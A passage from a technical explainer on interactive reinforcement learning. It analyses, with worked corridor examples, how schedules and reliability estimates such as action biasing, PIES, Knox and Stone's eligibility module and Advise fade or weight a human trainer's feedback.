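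The schedule matters less for Q-learning than for SARSA. Because Q-learning is off-policy (able to learn about one policy while following another), action biasing affects which experiences it collects but not the values it converges toward. In a task small enough to store the values in a table, the agent's estimates become accurate even if β never changes, provided it tries every action often enough. The designer could then remove the bias all at once at the end of training. DQN-TAMER, a deep-learning method built on Q-learning, nevertheless fades the feedback model during training.

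SARSA is on-policy, so its values reflect the agent's biased and random choices, and both β and ε must approach zero. But the agent must also try every action an unlimited number of times. Setting ε to 1/n on the nth visit to a state satisfies both requirements, because 1/n approaches zero while the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit.

### A mistaken trainer in the corridor

Suppose the trainer who mistakes the goal for a hazard in the two-cell corridor gives strong feedback, so that in cell 2 Ĥ is 1 for moving left and −1 for moving right. The agent uses action biasing, with β starting at 1 and falling by 2 per cent after each episode. Its action values are already accurate, at 0.81 for left and 1 for right.

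| Episodes completed | β | Right: 1 − β | Left: 0.81 + β | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | left |
| 50 | 0.364 | 0.636 | 1.174 | left |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.867 | 0.943 | left |
| 116 | 0.096 | 0.904 | 0.906 | left |
| 117 | 0.094 | 0.906 | 0.904 | right |

The agent knows the right answer from the start and still prefers the wrong action for 117 episodes. In general, bad advice wins as long as

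β > [Q(s, best) − Q(s, advised)] / [Ĥ(s, advised) − Ĥ(s, best)]

The threshold is the gap in Q divided by the gap in Ĥ, here 0.19 / 2 = 0.095. Halving the gap in Q, or doubling the gap in Ĥ, makes the mistake last 34 episodes longer. Mistakes far from the goal last longer because discounting brings the Q values there closer together. In the ten-cell corridor, the same mistake in cell 2 has a Q gap of 0.082 and lasts 159 episodes.

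The rule also shows why a weight that shrinks by a fixed percentage can be enough, although it never reaches zero. In a finite task with accurate values, the weight only has to fall below the lowest threshold in any state. If two actions are equally good, the threshold is zero, but then following the trainer's preference between them does no harm.

When the trainer's advice is good, removing its influence too early slows the agent down. In the ten-cell corridor, a correct trainer can lead the agent to the goal in ten moves, but one-step SARSA passes the reward back by only one cell per episode. If the designer removes the trainer's influence after five episodes, the first five cells still have values of zero, and the agent needs about 30 moves to wander through them instead of five. Almost any positive weight would have prevented this, since even a weight of 0.001 is enough to decide between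 two actions with values of zero. Keeping small weights for many more episodes therefore helps where the agent has learned nothing, and does little damage where it has learned that one action is clearly better.

### Exploration that ends before the bias

The number of episodes understates the effect of the mistake because the episodes also become longer. Suppose the trainer's advice in cell 1 is correct and ε is fixed at 0.1. While the agent still follows the bad advice in cell 2, it moves from there to the goal only by random action, which happens on 5 per cent of its visits to that cell. An episode then takes 41 moves on average instead of about two, so 117 episodes take about 4,800 moves.

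If the designer also reduces ε by 5 per cent after each episode, the episodes get longer as the agent explores less. The 117th episode takes about 15,000 moves on average, and the total rises to about 306,000. With ε at zero from the start, the first episode never ends, so β stays at 1 because it falls only at the end of an episode. Limiting the length of episodes or reducing β after every step would prevent this.

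Neither remedy replaces exploration, because the gap in Q that matters is between the agent's own estimates. An agent that starts with every value at 0 and has never reached the goal estimates the same value for left and right in cell 2. Its threshold is therefore zero, and a weight that shrinks by a fixed percentage never reaches zero, so the agent keeps turning back. If the weight does reach exactly zero, the two moves tie and the agent can choose between them at random. But if turning back earned even a small reward, the agent would value it above the untried move and keep doing it after the trainer's influence had gone. The designer therefore needs to keep ε above zero for some time after β has stopped affecting choices.

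An on-policy learner leaves the trap differently. With ε at 0.1, SARSA learns that turning back is worth only about 0.17, because the agent usually turns back again on its next visit to cell 2. The gap in Q is then 0.83 instead of 0.19, and β falls below the threshold of 0.41 after 44 episodes. Once the agent starts going straight to the goal, however, the value of turning back rises towards 0.80, and the gap narrows until the advice outweighs it again. If the estimates keep pace with the behaviour, the agent alternates between the two moves until about episode 114. A designer watching the scores might mistake this alternation for the effect of an unstable learning rate.

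### When the fading weight multiplies a reward

Reward shaping can use the same schedule. Knox and Stone note that an added reward that fades over time does not have to be based on a potential function, a restriction that applies to rewards that stay fixed. However, the learned values incorporate approval, so setting β to zero does not immediately remove its effects.

Suppose the mistaken trainer's model also gives 1 for moving right in cell 1 of the corridor. Going back and forth then earns β on every move, for a total of 10β, while finishing earns 1 − β. Going back and forth is therefore optimal when β is above 0.091. This is almost the same threshold as for action biasing, but the two techniques differ in what happens afterwards.

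In the extreme case, the agent learns with β at 1 until its values settle, and the designer then cuts β to zero. A Q-learning agent with action biasing has accurate values and moves right on its next visit to cell 2. An agent with reward shaping assigns a value of 10 to turning back and 0 to finishing, because the disapproval cancelled the reward for reaching the goal. With a step size of 0.1, each trip round the loop lowers the inflated values by only about 1 per cent, since each update uses another inflated value. The value of turning back therefore takes about 220 trips to fall below 1. Even then, the agent heads for the goal only if exploration has corrected the value of finishing.

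*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) fades a bonus linearly and proves that, once the bonus reaches zero, the return of any fixed policy equals its true return. The result does not cover changes that the bonus has already made to the agent's parameters.

Slow annealing reduces the problem because the learned values can adjust as the reward shrinks. The designer then has to match the schedule's speed to the learner's. With action biasing, the weight can fall as quickly as the agent's own knowledge allows.

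### Policy invariant explicit shaping

Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) is the method that Behboudian and colleagues proposed after finding the error in DPBA. The agent learns two sets of values from the same experience. One is the ordinary Q, learned from the environment reward. The other, written here as A, is the expected discounted sum of future advice, which SARSA learns by treating the advice as a reward. The agent chooses

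a = arg max [Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)]

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. C is therefore the number of episodes over which the influence lasts.

PIES lies between action biasing and reward shaping. Like reward shaping, it accounts for later advice, but it keeps the two sums in separate tables, so the designer can reduce the advice's influence without waiting for the agent to unlearn anything in Q. Behboudian and colleagues argue that a value function is a more general way to use advice than a model of immediate feedback, because it lets the agent reason about the long-term consequences of following the advice.

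That argument fails if approval already takes the future into account, as TAMER assumes. Suppose a correct trainer in the corridor gives 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left. For an agent that otherwise moves right, A in cell 2 is 1 for moving right but 1.71 for turning back, because turning back lets the agent collect approval again from cell 1. An agent using PIES would therefore turn back, even though the feedback was correct, until ξ fell below about 0.27, which takes 37 episodes if C is 50.

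Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on the four-cell grid, the 20 by 20 grid and cart pole, the same three tasks they had used for DPBA. For each task and kind of advice, they chose the decay length that gave the best learning curve.

| Task | Advice | Decay lengths tried (episodes) | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 by 2 grid | bad | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 |
| 2 by 2 grid | good | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 50 |
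| 20 by 20 grid | good | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 100 |
| Cart pole | good | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 200 |

On the small grid, the agent found the optimal policy despite the bad expert. Good advice made learning only slightly faster there, because SARSA already needed few episodes. The gains were clearer on the larger grid and in cart pole, where PIES learned faster than both SARSA and the corrected version of DPBA.

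These results show that fading advice can help when it is good and become harmless when it is bad, but not that one schedule can do both, because Behboudian and colleagues chose C and the learning rates separately for each expert. On the small grid, the best decay was the shortest they tried for the bad expert and the longest they tried for the good one. An even shorter decay might have suited the bad advice better, but shortening it far enough amounts to ignoring the expert, which someone who knew the advice was bad would do anyway. The two larger tasks had only good advice, so the experiments do not show how long PIES takes to recover from a bad expert on a task that is hard to explore.

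A designer who does not know how good the advice is has to either estimate its quality from the agent's results, for instance by treating each decision to follow it or not as a bandit problem, or fix C in advance and accept the risk.

Fading can also remove guidance that the agent still needs. Forbes and colleagues tested PIES on Montezuma's Revenge, but they applied the fading weight to a novelty bonus inside the reward, so their test is closer to annealed reward shaping than to the original method. Scores started well but fell as the bonus faded out, and they did not recover in the remaining half of training, when the agent learned from the environment reward alone. Forbes and colleagues attribute the good start to the bonus passing through better values as it shrank, because it had begun too large. A version of their own method that started with half the usual bonus learned faster, which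 supports this explanation. The environment reward still defined the right objective, but in such a sparse game it was not enough to sustain what the agent had learned.

### Fading a potential exactly

A shaping reward built from a potential can fade without giving up exact policy invariance, provided the designer applies the weight in the right place. Let w(k) be the weight at time step k. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form as

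F = γw(k+1)Φ(s′) − w(k)Φ(s)

The more obvious choice, w(k)[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)], does not have the same guarantee. Suppose a state has a potential of 1, and the weight falls from 1 to 0.9 between the step on which the agent arrives and the step on which it leaves. With γ = 0.9, the obvious form adds 0.9 to the reward on arrival and subtracts 0.9 one step later, which is 0.81 after discounting. The agent gains 0.09 by visiting the state, which equals the margin between the two moves in cell 1 of the corridor. The correct form adds 0.81 on arrival, so the two amounts cancel. This form is an instance of the changing potentials that Devlin and Kudenko proved safe, with w(k)Φ as the potential.

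The difference matters only when the weight w changes during an episode. If w falls only between episodes and final states have a potential of zero, the two formulas give the same rewards, and a fade like Knox and Stone's is exact with either formula. None of the schedule-based methods that Bahrpeyma classifies uses the correct formula for a weight that changes at every step.

An agent that replays stored experience might store a move when the weight is 0.9 and replay it when the weight is 0.2. It can recompute both potential terms with 0.2, which gives an ordinary fixed potential at the current weight, but if it updates only the arrival term, the potentials no longer cancel. Even when the agent recomputes both terms, the learning problem changes slightly each time the weight changes, and the theorem does not establish how well a neural network will learn under those changes.

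Since the weight w does not change the optimal policy, it does not have to reach zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving a learned potential throughout training. A designer might still reduce w over time so that a poor potential has less effect on exploration. If the potential depends on actions, Q also has to relearn a small amount after each reduction, as with Q augmentation.

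### Guidance as a shorter horizon

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give an account of what an agent gains from guidance while it lasts, and what it loses if the guidance stays too long. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), a guess at the optimal value of each state, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The agent then learns with a changed reward and a smaller discount factor:

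reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

discount factor: λγ

This λ is unrelated to the one in SARSA(λ). When λ is 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. When λ is 1, the heuristic has no effect and the agent solves the original task. Annealing means raising λ towards 1, so that the agent looks further ahead and relies less on the heuristic.

If the heuristic h holds the true values in the corridor, 0.9 for cell 1 and 1 for cell 2, the agent can choose correctly with λ at 0. From cell 2, moving right scores 1 and moving left scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If h wrongly gives cell 1 a value of 2 and leaves cell 2 at 1, with the goal at 0, staying in cell 1 scores highest until λ passes 0.91.

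Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap between a learned policy and the optimal one is the sum of two terms. The bias comes from solving the changed task instead of the original. The regret comes from solving the changed task imperfectly. A small λ makes the changed task easier, since the agent has fewer future steps to account for, and so tends to lower the regret for a given amount of experience. It also gives errors in the heuristic more influence. If h is within e of the optimal values everywhere, the bias is at most

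[(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²] × e

With γ = 0.9, this limit is 100e at λ = 0, about 30e at λ = 0.5 and about 2e at λ = 0.95. The limit is cautious because it still allows a bias of e at λ = 1, where the real bias is zero.

Cheng and colleagues show why the choice of heuristic matters, using a chain of ten states in which the best policy always moves right. They took one heuristic from the values of a random policy and another from those of a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose and fell along the chain in the same pattern as the optimal ones. With that heuristic, the agent found the optimal policy with λ at 0.5 or below. With the short-sighted policy's values, it failed at 0.5 and needed a λ closer to 1. A heuristic from a poor policy can therefore still be good if it compares states correctly.

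An ordinary potential, even an ideal one, does not shorten the horizon, because the learning algorithm still uses the original discount factor and searches for long-term effects. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) builds the potential with the original discount factor and trains the agent with a smaller one. The smaller factor can help while the agent's own estimates are poor, but if it stays small, final performance depends on the data used to build the potential. Raising it to the original value recovers the optimal policy at convergence.

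Cheng and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robot tasks, using 30 random seeds and a deep reinforcement learning algorithm called soft actor-critic. On a reaching task with a sparse reward, their agent learned much faster than soft actor-critic did, either alone or with potential-based shaping. On the other four tasks, they fitted the heuristic to returns recorded from earlier policies. The gain was small on one of these tasks, and on another the agent may have settled on a worse solution. Shortening the horizon with a heuristic of zero did not help, so the learned heuristic contributed useful information.

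These heuristics rank states, whereas a trainer's feedback mainly ranks actions within a state, so the results do not transfer directly to TAMER+RL. But they show that the best schedule for a limited amount of training can differ from the one the guarantee requires. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the best schedule Cheng and colleagues found kept λ almost constant at 0.95, and performance dropped when they held λ above 0.98. With that amount of training, the agent did better when trained with a small permanent bias than when trained on the original task.

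## Varying the influence across states while training continues

A fading weight works well if the trainer finishes before the agent starts to learn from environment reward, but badly if the trainer returns later. In Mountain Car, a weight that starts at 100 and falls by 2 per cent an episode is about 0.23 after 300 episodes. If the trainer then tries to correct the car, a difference of 1 in predicted approval counts for less than a quarter of a time step, so the agent will hardly react.

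Raising the weight again creates a different problem, because a single weight applies in every state. In the corridor, the agent needed 117 episodes to stop following the advice of the trainer who mistook the goal for a hazard. Suppose that trainer later praises a move in cell 1, and the designer resets the weight to 1 so that the praise affects the agent's choices. The old advice in cell 2 also regains its full strength, and the agent spends another 117 episodes turning back.

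Knox and colleagues therefore wanted the influence to rise and fall with the history of the trainer's feedback. They call learning from both signals at once "simultaneous TAMER+RL". The algorithm's eligibility module sets the influence and records how recently the trainer was active in each region of the state space.

### Four properties, two of them opposed

Knox and Stone want four things from an agent that a person can train at any time:

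- It behaves steadily, since nobody can judge actions that keep changing.
- It responds to feedback quickly and visibly, which also helps the trainer learn how to teach.
- It lets a trainer who arrives late keep the good parts of what it has learned from environment reward and criticise the rest.
- It gives the feedback model more influence where training was recent than where training was long ago.

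Knox and Stone point out that the second and third properties conflict. A trainer who arrives after 20 episodes wants to comment on the policy the agent has by then. If the first key press gives the feedback model control, the trainer sees a clear response but can no longer observe that policy, because the agent now follows a model trained on one label. If the agent keeps its policy, the trainer sees no effect and may conclude that the keys do nothing.

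Control sharing also has trouble with the first property. If the feedback model chooses the action with probability 0.5, independently at each step, control switches on about half of all steps. At seven steps a second, it switches three or four times a second, too often for a trainer to tell which controller a press applies to.

### The eligibility module, line by line

The module borrows the eligibility traces with which SARSA(λ) marks recently visited states, but it leaves Q alone. Its traces only record where training took place. It needs three lines:

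during training: eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + a·fᵢ)

without training: eᵢ ← d·eᵢ

when choosing an action: β = c (e·f) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The list f contains the current state's features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Knox and Stone use a grid of radial basis functions, so a few neighbouring features are active in any state. Each feature has a trace e, which rises by a·f, up to a maximum of 1, at each step during training and shrinks by the factor d at each step outside it. The last line averages the traces, weighted by how active each feature is, and multiplies the average by c. The influence therefore lies between 0 and c, and equals c in every state if all the traces are 1.

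Suppose there are four overlapping features, with a = 0.2 and c = 100. The agent spends three training steps in a state where f = (1, 0.5, 0, 0). The first trace rises by 0.2 a step and the second by 0.1, which gives e = (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0). The last column assumes a decay factor of 0.99.

| Features of the current state | e·f | Sum of f | β | β after 100 untrained steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
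| (1, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 50 | 18 |
| (0, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0.15 | 1.5 | 10 | 3.7 |
| (0, 0, 0.5, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The influence is strong in the trained state, weak in its neighbour, and zero in the distant state. If each cell of the corridor had separate features, feedback in cell 1 would not change the weight in cell 2.

A decay factor of 0.99 makes the fade easy to see, but it halves the influence in 69 steps, less than one Mountain Car episode. In an earlier version of the module, Knox and colleagues used 0.9998, which halves the influence in about 3,500 steps and reduces it to roughly a tenth over 100 episodes. With that factor, the 50 in the table would fall only to 49 after 100 steps.

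The rise is much faster. In the trained state, β is 17 after one training step, 83 after five and 100 after ten, which takes less than a second and a half at seven steps a second. Knox and Stone describe the gradual rise as their compromise between responding to the trainer and keeping the learned policy, but in any one place it preserves that policy only briefly. A moving car spreads its training steps over many places, so the trainer's influence takes over the whole task more slowly.

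In the 2011 version by Knox and colleagues, the traces rose only on steps with feedback, and they rose at once rather than gradually. Each trace took the larger of its decayed old value and the current feature, so one press in the example would have lifted β straight to 83. In the 2012 version, the trainer switches training on and off with a button, and the traces rise at every step while training is on, apparently whether or not the trainer presses an approval key.

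The new rule helps with delayed feedback. A press refers to something the agent did a moment ago, and a fast agent has moved on by then, so the older rule raised the influence in states slightly after the ones the trainer was judging. But under the new rule, time without presses also counts as training. If the mistaken trainer switches training on to praise a move in cell 1, every pass through cell 2 on the way to the goal also raises the trace there, and the old advice starts to regain influence without any new press.

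The newer update also stops the decay everywhere while training is on, because a trace does not change while its feature is inactive. In a long session, a region the trainer dealt with in the first minute keeps as much influence as one from the last minute. This falls short of the fourth property. A designer could fix it by also decaying inactive traces during training.

Knox and Stone recommend features that generalise across states, which need not be the features that Q or Ĥ uses. Wider features spread the influence further from the trained states, to states where Ĥ's predictions may be guesses. Dividing by the sum of f also makes β depend only on the proportions of the features. A state with f = (0.01, 0.005, 0, 0), which the features barely cover, also gets a β of 50. This hardly matters on a grid that covers the whole state space, but with sparse features the module could give strong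 influence in states far from any training.

### Why control sharing needs state features only

Under action biasing, each action can have its own β, and Knox and Stone give the module a separate grid of features for each action. Under control sharing, β is the probability that the feedback model determines the action. The agent needs this probability before it selects an action, so the features can describe only the state, and the module needs just one grid.

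Separate weights for each action keep the feedback model's influence close to what the trainer judged, but they can reverse the model's ranking of actions. If Ĥ predicts 0.4 for a recently trained action with a β of 50, and 0.5 for another with a β of 10, the first gets a bonus of 20 and the second a bonus of 5. The bonuses then favour the action with the lower prediction because the trainer saw it more recently. A single weight per state avoids this, but it gives the model the same influence over actions the trainer never saw.

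The scale factor c also has a different effect in control sharing. Knox and Stone set it to 2 for Mountain Car, so the feedback model determines every action in a state once the average trace there reaches 0.5. In the example above, this takes three training steps.

### Starting early and starting late

The larger test of simultaneous learning is the 120-session Mountain Car experiment that compared action biasing with reward shaping. For each technique, two trainers each ran ten sessions starting after 0 episodes, ten after 20 and ten after 60. Action biasing significantly outperformed SARSA(λ) alone at all three starting times, both over the full 500 episodes and over the last 100. Some of the late starters' advantage came from easier starting positions before training began. After correcting for this, Knox and colleagues found that the confidence intervals of the 60-episode group and the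 stronger SARSA(λ) baseline overlapped slightly.

A few of these sessions produced feedback models so flawed that an agent following them alone would loop forever from some starting positions. Agents that used these models through action biasing did about as well as the rest, averaging −99, −103 and −103 per episode for the three starting times, against −98, −102 and −104. This is direct evidence that an agent learning from environment reward can use the good parts of a bad model, although it comes from few sessions and one easy task.

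Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments used the newer module and added control sharing and cart pole. One of the authors did all the training, with c near the top of the range of weights that had worked in sequential learning:

| Task | Early start | Late start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | 16 episodes of training from the first episode | 12 episodes of training after 20 without |
| Cart pole | 12 episodes of training from the first episode | 8 episodes of training after 25 without |

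Each condition needs its own training sessions here because the trainer is reacting to one particular run, whereas in sequential learning one recorded session can be reused for several conditions. Sessions took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart pole, and each condition had three runs.

Both techniques did better than SARSA(λ) alone in every condition. The smallest gain was for control sharing on cart pole with a late start, where the agents still earned almost twice as much reward. Early training led to higher average reward than late training, as Knox and Stone had expected, since approval is most helpful before the agent has learned much.

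To test whether a late trainer should discard what the agent has already learned, Knox and Stone dropped the untrained opening episodes from the late group and the same number of closing episodes from the early group. This left each group with 480 episodes of Mountain Car or 125 of cart pole, with training starting in the first episode counted. The groups then differed mainly in whether the agent already had some experience of environment reward. The experienced agents did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, despite getting four fewer episodes of training.

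Knox and Stone write that this comparison "conclusively" shows the benefit of training after some autonomous learning, although they acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical significance. The comparison cannot be conclusive, because even if every experienced agent beat every fresh one, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, there being 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. Three wins and a tie are also weak evidence taken together. If prior learning made no difference, three untied comparisons would still all favour it one time in eight. On cart pole, a single run in which the pole stays up for a long time can also dominate an average of three.

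The three runs show that the algorithm works for someone who understands it, and reward doubled even in the least favourable condition, which is hard to dismiss. But three runs are too few to rank action biasing against control sharing, or to predict how well someone unfamiliar with the algorithm would do. In the workshop version, Knox and Stone more accurately called the same results a "proof of concept".

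Neither experiment compared the module with a single weight that rises during training and falls afterwards. Knox and Stone say the older techniques would be too brittle for simultaneous learning without the module. Their reasons are good, but the claim is untested, and a single weight might do almost as well on Mountain Car, where the car passes through most of the useful states in every episode.

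### If the trainer never leaves

Once training stops for good, every trace shrinks by the same factor at each step, so the module works like annealing, with the same guarantee under the same conditions. Recovery from bad advice can be slow. For example, suppose all traces in a state are at 1, c is 100, and the wrong action takes one extra time step but Ĥ rates it higher by 1. With a decay factor of 0.9998, the bad advice outweighs the extra step for about 23,000 steps, or 230 episodes of 100 steps.

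If training never stops, the influence is not guaranteed to fade, and it can stay high even when training is rare. With a = 0.2 and the same decay factor, one training step in every thousand keeps the trace of a fully active feature above 0.8. At seven steps a second, that is one training step roughly every two and a half minutes. A trainer who leaves the training button on and walks away also keeps the influence high, because the traces then never decay.

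Knox and Stone designed the module for its qualitative behaviour, and doubt that anyone can assess its theoretical correctness "without brittle assumptions about the human". A theorem would have to assume that the trainer eventually stops giving feedback, or that the feedback becomes correct if it continues. The first assumption is plausible, since *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that people tend to give less feedback over time. The second is harder to defend, because MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's ratings of an action depend on how the agent has been behaving.

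People may also stop giving feedback before the agent has converged. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) simulates this and finds that earlier algorithms learn less well once the feedback ends. The module's traces decay with time, so a region the agent rarely visits loses its guidance even if the agent has learned nothing there from environment reward. *GUIDE* (2024) instead trains a neural network to imitate the person's feedback during the session and uses it to supply feedback afterwards, so that the agent's total reward changes as little as possible. This preserves the trainer's mistakes along with the guidance.

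A changing state potential would leave the optimal policy unchanged however long the trainer stayed, but it would lose the comparison between actions. Nobody seems to have combined adaptive shaping with live feedback from a trainer. None of the additive shaping methods that Bahrpeyma reviewed adapts to live interaction with a trainer. The review includes a method that adjusts the weight on a shaping reward according to the environment reward it leads to, but lists no theorem that this method preserves the optimal policy.

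### When people correct the agent instead of rating it

Robots that learn under supervision pose the same problem in a different form, because the person can take over the controls at any moment. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded when people took over, using eight participants, three simulated manipulation tasks and 24 runs. The robot's last action before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, but takeovers followed a stretch of steps without progress. The person's corrections were often poor, which is a reason to treat them as guidance and not as the right answer.

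Their method gives a bonus b to each step on which the person was in control, and learns two sets of values. The task values, Q, come from the environment reward alone. The optimistic values, which guide the policy, add the bonus but take everything after the current step from the task values:

Q_opt(s, a) = r + bonus + γQ(s′, a′)

Suppose the bonus b is 0.5, and the person in the corridor takes over in cell 1 and moves right. If a single set of values included the bonus, turning back in cell 2 would be worth 2.37, as it was under reward shaping. With two sets, moving right in cell 1 is worth 1.4, and turning back in cell 2 is still worth 0.81, less than the 1 for reaching the goal. The bonus acts like predicted approval under action biasing, with a discount factor of zero. In simulations with b between 0.01 and 0.5, success stayed stable with two sets of values but fell with one set as the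 bonus grew.

The bonus has no schedule. The agent samples its stored experience uniformly, so the average bonus for an action in a state is b times the share of visits in which a person was in control. After 10 visits under a person's control and 90 under the agent's, the average bonus is a tenth of b. Unlike the module's traces, this influence fades as the agent gains experience with that action in that state, so the guidance lasts longer in rarely visited states.

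Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus leaves no lasting bias because takeovers become rare as the robot improves. The module depends on the same condition, and the bonus persists if a person keeps intervening. The full method also trains the policy to imitate the stored corrections, with a fixed weight of about 0.1 that does not fade when the takeovers stop. The argument about the bonus does not cover this imitation term, so the final policy can still favour the actions people took, even where the environment reward favours others.

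The robots trained this way succeeded more often and needed fewer takeovers than the others in a comparison of six methods. The comparison covered 48 runs, with four people intervening on two simulated tasks.

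## Setting the influence by the trainer's reliability

The eligibility module raises the feedback model's influence wherever the trainer has been active, whether or not the trainer's feedback was correct. If the trainer who mistakes the goal for a hazard keeps disapproving of moving right in cell 2, the bad advice keeps its full weight. An agent that also learns from environment reward gathers some evidence about which advice is good, and it can use this evidence instead of a schedule to set the influence.

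### Agreement with the learner's own policies

Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, raises the weight on human feedback when the trainer's preferred actions match those of the agent's best policies. The agent stores several policies learned from environment reward, each with a score, such as the number of lines it clears per game of Tetris. It also builds one policy from the human feedback alone. The influence weight is

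β = Σ (scoreᵢ × matchᵢ) / Σ scoreᵢ

where matchᵢ measures how often the feedback policy and stored policy i choose the same action. If two stored policies clear 300 and 100 lines, and agree with the trainer on 80 and 40 per cent of moves, β is 0.7.

Agreement is evidence of a good trainer only if the learner is already fairly good. Suppose each choice is between two actions, the learner picks the better one with probability q, the trainer does so with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

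pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A learner that is right 90 per cent of the time agrees on 74 per cent of choices with a trainer who is right 80 per cent of the time, and on 50 per cent with a trainer who guesses. A learner that is right half the time agrees with both trainers on 50 per cent of choices, so its rate of agreement does not distinguish them. A learner that is right only 30 per cent of the time agrees less often with the good trainer than with the one who guesses.

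The weight is therefore least informative at the start, when the trainer can help most. Dividing by the total score makes this worse, because stored policies that clear 3 lines and 1 line produce the same β as policies that clear 300 and 100. A trainer who shares the agent's mistake also gets a higher weight than one who corrects it.

Four people with little knowledge of the tasks trained agents in Tetris and in Keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which three players try to keep the ball from two others. They gave feedback at most five times per game in Tetris and at most twice per episode in Keepaway, where about one signal in ten was deliberately wrong. In both tasks, agents with the agreement-based weight did significantly better than agents without a trainer. In Tetris, they also beat agents whose weight on the feedback shrank after each game. That advantage may have come from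 keeping the trainer's influence for longer rather than from basing it on agreement, because the Tetris runs lasted up to 5,000 games and Sridharan did not test a constant weight.

### Labels that are right with a given probability

Advise, the method that Griffith and colleagues proposed in place of action biasing and control sharing, does not convert approval into a number of points. It reads each signal as a label stating that the last action was right or wrong, and assumes that the label is correct with probability C. The probability that an action is optimal, given only its own labels, is

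C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

where Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for that action in that state. With C = 0.8 and a surplus of two approvals, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Each additional approval multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here, so two approvals give odds of 16 to 1. If C is 0.5, labels change nothing.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one optimal action, so approval of one action counts against the others. An action's share becomes C raised to its own Δ, times (1 − C) raised to the sum of the other actions' Δ. If the trainer has twice approved of moving right in cell 2 and never commented on moving left, the shares are 0.64 and 0.04, again a ratio of 16 to 1.

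The agent multiplies this distribution by its own probabilities that each action is best, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Two approvals have these effects in cell 2:

| Agent's own probability that right is best | Probability of moving right after two approvals |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 |

No schedule is necessary, because the trainer's influence on a choice shrinks as the agent's own estimates become more certain. The learner does have to estimate the probability that each action is best. Bayesian Q-learning does this by repeatedly sampling a value for each action from its current uncertainty and counting how often each action's value is highest. Its estimates tend to become certain too quickly, so Griffith and colleagues tuned an exploration setting by hand for each game.

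The scores below use the same scale as those for the other techniques on Pac-Man and Frogger, where 0 means no better than the learner without feedback. A program again gave the feedback in place of a human trainer.

| Feedback | Advise, Pac-Man | Action biasing, Pac-Man | Advise, Frogger | Action biasing, Frogger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After every action, always right | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
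| After every action, right 55% of the time | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| After one action in ten, always right | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| After half of the actions, right 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Advise did better in six of the eight comparisons and never did noticeably worse than the learner alone. It had an advantage, though, because it used the true value of C each time, while action biasing kept the settings that had worked best with perfect feedback. C also does not depend on the size of the task, which is a fairer argument for Advise. In the larger version of Frogger, Advise still sped up learning without new settings, while the influence of the other techniques faded too early to help.

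A designer will rarely know the true value of C. When it was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless, since two approvals then give odds of only 1.5 to 1. An estimate of 1.0 made learning faster than the correct value did. Griffith and colleagues recommend a slight overestimate, but warn that overestimating can lead to a suboptimal policy, especially if feedback is rare. For example, if C is set to exactly 1 in the formula, a single "wrong" label rules an action out. The agent never tries that action again, so the trainer cannot correct the label.

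A harder problem is that Advise assumes the trainer knows the right action and that random noise sometimes corrupts the feedback. The trainer who mistakes the goal for a hazard makes the same mistake every time. After ten disapprovals of moving right in cell 2, the formula gives odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one, against the move. The agent's growing certainty can eventually outweigh these odds if the trainer leaves, but each further disapproval multiplies them by 4. Labels that depend on the agent's past behavior cause similar trouble, because the trainer then judges early and late actions by different standards. Zhang and colleagues cite a later study that validated Advise with human trainers, so these errors need not make it fail in practice.

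Random noise is easier to deal with. In tests on three tasks, the method in *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) learned from feedback with up to 40 per cent noise.

### Estimating reliability from several trainers

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) extends Advise to several trainers and estimates C during learning. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds on Advise, with a crowd providing the feedback.

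With several trainers, how often they agree can indicate how reliable each one is before the agent has learned anything. Suppose three trainers label the same two-way choices, make independent mistakes, and are right 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time. The first and second agree on 74 per cent of choices, the first and third on 58 per cent, and the second and third on 56 per cent. Only two sets of accuracies would produce these figures, the true ones and 10, 20 and 40 per cent. If we assume that most trainers are better than chance, we can rule out the second set.

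The calculation fails if the trainers share a misconception. If three people all think the goal is a hazard, they agree perfectly, and the agent concludes that they are all reliable. The agent can detect that kind of mistake only from the environment reward.

### Choosing by measured return

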